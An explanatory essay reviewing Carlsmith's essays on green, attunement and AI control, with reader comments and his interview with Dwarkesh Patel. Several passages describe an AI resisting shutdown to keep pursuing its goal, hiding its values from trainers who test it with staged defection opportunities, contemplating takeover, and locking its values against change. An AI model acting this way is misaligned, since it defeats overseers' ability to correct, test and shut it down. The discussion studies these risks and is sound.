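Some benefits may be available only to people who sincerely care. Wentworth's readers made this argument about love after he published *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* (2025), in which he compared a button that would repair his oxytocin receptors to a syringe of heroin. He thought either would give him a powerful new desire at the expense of his existing values. He worried most about ambition, because loving companionship is easier for most people to achieve than, say, building a successful company.

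One reader answered by comparing love to alcohol at parties, where people relax because they know everyone else has lowered their guard too. When two people know they love each other, each can expect the other to overlook flaws and act in good faith, so alliances form more easily and hold better. Another reader guessed that organisations where many people value their relationships for their own sake need less hierarchy and secrecy, so they can be more ambitious.

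If these readers are right, Wentworth was too quick to infer from green being a terminal value that it isn't needed for other goals. A terminal value can be useful because the person who has it isn't calculating. He could work out by general reasoning that people who love each other make good allies, but that wouldn't make him love anyone. He would then have to weigh the benefit against the risk to his other values, and he has said that he wouldn't press the button. The argument also applies to green most easily if green is a form of love, since a redwood can't form an alliance. So the commenters who love widely but dislike green weaken both this defence of green and Wentworth's account of it.

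One commenter on Carlsmith's essay questioned the idea that people have a small set of internal values and a large set of beliefs about the outside world. The commenter thought their own sense of which stories are excellent, or which theorems are elegant, had picked up many real patterns from the world, much as their beliefs had. If that is right, someone who feels nothing in front of a redwood may have failed to notice something about it, just as someone bored by a theorem may not have understood it yet. But a mathematician can take the bored person through the proof and point out the clever step. Carlsmith couldn't explain to his own satisfaction why felling the tree would be wrong, so he has nothing comparable to show Wentworth.

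## Whether attunement and green help with AI safety

### Choosing what to want

In "On attunement", Carlsmith tries to describe the kind of noticing that someone unmoved by a redwood might be missing. He starts from LessWrong's usual division of rationality into epistemic (forming accurate beliefs) and instrumental (achieving your goals). Instrumental rationality is broad enough to include social skills and riding a bicycle, but neither kind helps you choose which goals are worth having for their own sake. Carlsmith calls that skill "terminal rationality". Without it, a rationalist can point out that a goal rests on a factual mistake, but can offer little help beyond that.

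The gap is widest for people who, like Yudkowsky, are moral anti-realists, meaning they don't believe in moral facts independent of what anyone cares about. On their view, goals come from the heart, which is red in the colour scheme. Knowledge helps people get power, and power helps them achieve their goals, so rationality serves red even though it is usually seen as blue. Morality is then one thing a heart might happen to care about, alongside paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal that a powerful AI might pursue. Carlsmith notes that this fits badly with effective altruism, since many of its founding philosophers lean towards moral realism. They want to be able to tell someone who maximises suffering that he is wrong, not only that they are ready to fight him.

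Carlsmith thinks the anti-realists are probably right at some level, but that their account leaves out how people find out what matters to them. His main example is the novelist Zadie Smith, who for much of her life hated Joni Mitchell's singing, which sounded to her like wailing. One day her husband played Mitchell in the car on the way to Tintern Abbey, a ruined monastery in Wales, and she hated it as usual. When they arrived, she wandered into the roofless building, looked out at the hills, and found herself humming a strange piece of music. Mitchell's songs now make her cry uncontrollably, so she won't listen to them around other people.

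Smith doesn't seem to have learned any new fact about the music, so blue doesn't explain the change very well. Carlsmith doesn't think red explains it either, if red means whichever desire is strongest. Hunger and lust are often more intense than experiences like Smith's, yet he trusts them far less as guides to what to do with his life. He concedes that attunement may be a mixture of knowledge and desire, and that his trust in it may just be a fact about him. He doesn't think everyone forms their values this way.

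Carlsmith also argues that people will have to make enormous decisions about AGI before philosophers have explained where values come from, so they should use everything they know about goodness, including the parts they can't yet justify. A friend of his, a moral realist, fears that anti-realists will build AIs that only ask what they want and never what is good. Carlsmith thinks the friend is too confident about realism, but he also thinks anti-realists should share a version of the fear. If attunement is how people discover what they care about most, a future without it would go wrong by their own standards.

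### How experience changes values

One commenter explained attunement by describing how a brain might learn what to value. A textbook goal-seeking agent has one part that proposes plans and predicts their results, and another, the "utility function box", that scores each prediction. The agent then carries out the plan that scores best. In Carlsmith's colours, the box is red and the predictor is blue. The agent also has black, because power helps with most goals, and white only if the box happens to favour it, but it has no green.

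The commenter thought the human brain was close to this, with two changes. First, the box starts out blank or random, and innate drives edit it throughout life. This resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards and gradually learns which situations lead to them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, came to favour certain patterns of stones in Go, though nobody had programmed it to. In the same way, a hippie can come to see beauty in the cycle of life without having a gene for it. Second, the human box can approve of anything a person can think about, including rules, virtues and kinds of experience, not just future states of the world.

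Experience inevitably changes what people value, and people can come to value being changed. Some of them may then write essays arguing that attunement is important.

The commenter pointed out that people also dread such changes, like becoming addicted to heroin, being brainwashed or ceasing to care about their children. Carlsmith writes at length about the changes people welcome but doesn't mention these. Another reader suggested that green experiences always seem to make people fonder of what they encounter, and a reply offered wasps as a counterexample. Someone who walks too close to a wasp nest, not knowing better, will notice wasp nests ever afterwards and find new meaning in them. This fits Carlsmith's description of attunement rather well, but nobody would call it that. The reply argued that "attunement" applies only to good things, just as "contamination" applies only to bad ones.

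This explains Carlsmith's view more than it refutes it. He had already allowed that attunement might be built from knowledge and desire, and a feeling that originates in the brain's reward system can still be worth trusting. But if people only call an experience attunement once they approve of how it changed someone, he can no longer use the label as evidence that the change was good. He could answer that attunement turns attention outwards and quiets other desires, which would probably rule out heroin. It wouldn't rule out brainwashing so easily, because a new cult member may also feel that he is finally seeing the world as it is.

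The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar problem in *Joe Carlsmith*, an interview from August 2024. If the good is whatever you would endorse after reflection, any process of reflection seems to justify its own result. Carlsmith agreed that if someone gradually turned him into a creature that cared only about paperclips, he would end up saying that he had discovered the truth. People therefore have to decide which kinds of change they trust, and he said that this decision already depends on what they care about. He offers no neutral test, and the commenter's model suggests that none may exist.

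Another commenter hinted at a different way to fill the gap, in which an agent starts out uncertain about its own utility function and has to discover it. On this view, Smith's visit to the abbey showed her something about values she already had. This would give anti-realists a kind of terminal rationality, but it assumes that her values were already definite. If experience was still changing them, there may have been no fact beforehand about whether she "really" loved Mitchell.

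The commenter who thought their sense of excellence had picked up real patterns from the world could accept the learning model too. AlphaZero's preferences contain information about Go, but it prefers positions that lead to winning because its designers rewarded winning. A program rewarded for losing would learn equally real patterns but prefer the opposite positions. So an AI could be extremely receptive to the world and still come to love the wrong things. Carlsmith told Patel that he couldn't see how an AI whose only intuitions favoured paperclips would reason its way to a rich human morality. Attunement is unlikely to make an AI safe unless training has already given it something like human drives.

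### Corrigibility as a kind of green

In "On green", Carlsmith connects green to AI safety more directly by reading several lines of technical research as attempts to formalise it. These include work on corrigibility (building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off), low-impact agents (which would do their job while disturbing little else) and soft optimisation (pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes). All this work reflects a hope that a powerful AI could want somewhat different things than humans do without destroying everything humans value. In a note, Carlsmith cites a piece by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that also calls such concepts green.

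Yudkowsky has largely given up on corrigibility research. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which is reasoning that chooses actions by their results. An AI that wants to bring you coffee has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't bring the coffee if it is switched off, and the same is true of almost any other goal. Yudkowsky writes that MIRI researchers tried and failed to specify an agent that would accept being shut down but wouldn't seek it. He compares training an intelligent system to be corrigible with training one that understands arithmetic to answer that 222 plus 222 is 555.

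Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky overstates the significance of MIRI's failure. He allows that green may not be coherent enough to build into a machine, but suggests that the problem could be a philosophy that leaves people unable to recognise it.

He says more in his notes about what that philosophy might be missing. Yudkowsky and his followers often assume that a rational agent has a utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the universe. The usual argument for this is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a function *u* such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of *p* × *u* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers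 A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Carlsmith imagines the theorem's setting as a conversation with God before the creation, where you and God choose a world that neither of you will be part of. Green preferences are hard to state in this setting because they depend on what is already in the world, such as which people exist, which college someone has built and what will happen if you do nothing. He challenges readers to write a utility function that respects such things, and warns that philosophers who try tend to run into problems quickly. For example, giving priority to people who already exist violates transitivity when combined with a few other strong intuitions.

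If green preferences can't fit into a utility function, a green mind would be a different sort of agent from the one that many arguments about AI risk describe. The title of a December 2024 LessWrong post that links to "On green" is a question about whether a "VNM-agent", one that satisfies the theorem's axioms, is one of several options for what minds can grow into. But even if humans have such preferences, a very capable AI might not keep them. Inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to choose a plan that is worse by its own standards than another available plan, so the AI might remove its green preferences as it would any other flaw.

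The learning model supports a more promising reply to Yudkowsky. If an evaluator can approve of rules and habits as well as outcomes, an AI could value accepting correction for its own sake, and the coffee argument would be somewhat weaker. But the commenter also described an agent that cares so strongly about the future that it modifies itself to stop experience from changing its values again. The model allows both kinds of agent and doesn't explain how to produce the first.

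Patel gave the human parallel of a child raised in a religion, who may want to keep going to church because the religion has taught the child to want more religious teaching. Carlsmith agreed that an AI could be like this, and imagined one going to confession, admitting that it had been thinking about takeover and asking for more training. Like Carlsmith, such an AI would value having its values changed. But it would want its trainers to change them, whereas nobody was trying to make Smith love Joni Mitchell. An AI whose idea of what mattered changed through an experience like Smith's at Tintern Abbey would alarm anyone working on corrigibility. Carlsmith finds green in both attunement and corrigibility, but an AI with more of one could easily have less of the other.

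### Respect for a mind that might kill you

Green could also make people less safe by encouraging them to defer to dangerous minds. The reader who would feel blessed to meet the alien emissary, and would accept being killed by it, shows how this might happen. Carlsmith is much more cautious. He writes that great intelligence doesn't make the emissary good, and that humans should keep judging it by their own standards, "not to mention, the not-dying bit". He lists "getting-eaten-by-aliens" among the risks of the respect he recommends. In a note, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice that humans should be "compliant, peace-loving, industrious, and humble" towards superintelligent civilisations, and says he has various questions about it.

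Carlsmith would reserve the additional regard for beings that meet certain moral criteria, strict enough to exclude abusers and exploiters but loose enough to allow for different values. The hard part with AI is finding out whether it meets them. He illustrated this for Patel with an analogy he called silly, in which you wake up to find that Nazi children are training you to be a good Nazi soldier or butler. You understand what they want but don't share their values. If they stage an obviously fake opportunity to defect to the Allies, you can tell it is fake, so your response is poor evidence of what you would do if the opportunity were real.

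Patel objected that an AI is more like a toddler who grows up under this training and might well end up a Nazi. Carlsmith agreed that much of the hope lies in shaping an AI's values before it is clever enough to hide them. If that failed, people could end up offering respect to an AI that had only learned to look as if it deserved it.

### When control is justified

Much of Patel's worry was that humans would be too controlling. He thought part of the vision of alignment sounded like enslaving a god. Tests that tempt an AI to misbehave reminded him of Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign, in which the regime invited criticism and then purged the critics. Carlsmith was disturbed by how easily such comparisons came. He replied that AIs may not be moral patients, and that the suffering and lack of consent in human slavery may be absent. He refused to choose between an enslaved god and a loss of control,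 but his alternative was mostly a plea for careful discussion before anyone does something irreversible.

Patel then argued the opposite side, calling this sort of unease "vibes-based reasoning". He said environmentalists set back the fight against climate change by opposing nuclear power because it didn't look green. People who are uncomfortable about altering an AI's mind, because it would be wrong to brainwash a human, may be making a similar mistake, he suggested. Carlsmith answered with the story of Timothy Treadwell, from the documentary *Grizzly Man*, which he also uses at the start of the series. Treadwell spent summers among Alaskan grizzly bears, approaching them with gentleness and reverence. He carried no bear mace and put no fence around his camp, and a bear ate him. Carlsmith meant that a creature can deserve moral concern and still kill you. This is a good warning against too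 much gentleness, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular feeling of unease is a response to a real wrong.

Carlsmith was clearer about when control is justified. He said nearly everyone accepts that self-defence permits uses of power that would otherwise be wrong, so stopping AIs from killing or violently disempowering people can justify a good deal of yang. He added that the position of people who carelessly invent their own aggressor is a little different. He wanted to keep self-defence separate from attempts to steer the long-term future. Patel suspected that alignment researchers defend their work as the former while really pursuing the latter, out of a general pessimism about where history goes when left alone. Patel compared this pessimism to Stalin's fear that capitalist farming would swamp the Soviet experiment. Carlsmith agreed that people conflate the two goals, and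 said he had written the series partly in response.

For the long term, he favours gradual change in which many people can react and adjust, and he rejects the idea of finding the right dictator. Green makes a practical difference here, because two people could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about how tightly anyone should control the future afterwards.

Spreading power doesn't solve the technical problem, however. Patel suggested that competition between many AI developers might preserve a balance of power. Carlsmith replied that this helps humans only if some developers can control their systems. If they all use similar methods, they may all fail in similar ways, and the superintelligences that check one another might not include any that serve human interests. This supports the critical reviewer's view that technical alignment is more urgent than questions of value.

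Carlsmith also made two practical suggestions. One was to make civilisation a good deal for AIs, much as political institutions do for people, so that AIs have less reason to rebel. The other was to avoid training an AI to insist on one answer to a disputed question, such as whether God exists, because its developers then can't use it to discover that they were wrong. Both suggestions fit green's respect and attunement, but a follower of blue and black could adopt them for purely strategic reasons.

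### Loving without trusting

The series ends with "Loving a world you don't trust", in which Carlsmith looks for a balance between control and acceptance in an indifferent universe. He describes relating to the world with a kind of "existential positive" while still facing the bad things in it, and explains how by drawing on mother love, loyalty, innocence, tragedy and forgiveness. On this view, the reader who would feel blessed by the emissary can be grateful for the meeting without lowering their guard. Carlsmith also discusses how green can lead people to avoid looking at the consequences of things, which reminded one EA Forum reader of Kait Rokowski's line "All that blood was never once beautiful, it was always just red."

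A LessWrong commenter said these ideas didn't resonate with them and asked whether Carlsmith was describing his own psychology or something other people ought to feel. The ideas reminded them of efforts in Chinese history to redirect people's spirituality and love of their parents toward the sovereign, and they suggested being suspicious of emotions applied outside their original domain. They also wondered whether Carlsmith's fondness for liberal norms and respect for boundaries came from experience with humans, and might mislead him about a world with AGI, where economies of scale could be far greater.

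That second doubt matters more for safety, because those norms are what Carlsmith would like people and AIs to live by. He had told Patel that they are powerful as well as good, because secure boundaries save resources that conflict would waste, and nice people are better to trade with. But he didn't think this would necessarily be enough against a ruthless competitor, and he said that liberal institutions can't survive arbitrarily vicious citizens. So he seems to accept that whether the norms work depends on what kind of beings live under them.

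The reviewer who voted for every post in the series wrote that it would be nice to deal with superintelligence through niceness and boundaries, but that no viable plan for doing so exists. Another commenter wanted a more mathematical follow-up specifying when people should and shouldn't pursue a goal single-mindedly.

Carlsmith never claimed to have such a plan. In his introduction to the series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he warns that philosophy can become "distracting candy" for people who would rather avoid the technical problems. He thinks concrete predictions matter most, and that anyone who believes AI has a substantial chance of killing everybody needs little philosophy to get to work. In October 2024, he lectured on the essays to a Stanford class on AI alignment research. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the character and constitution of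 its model Claude, according to Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and competition*.
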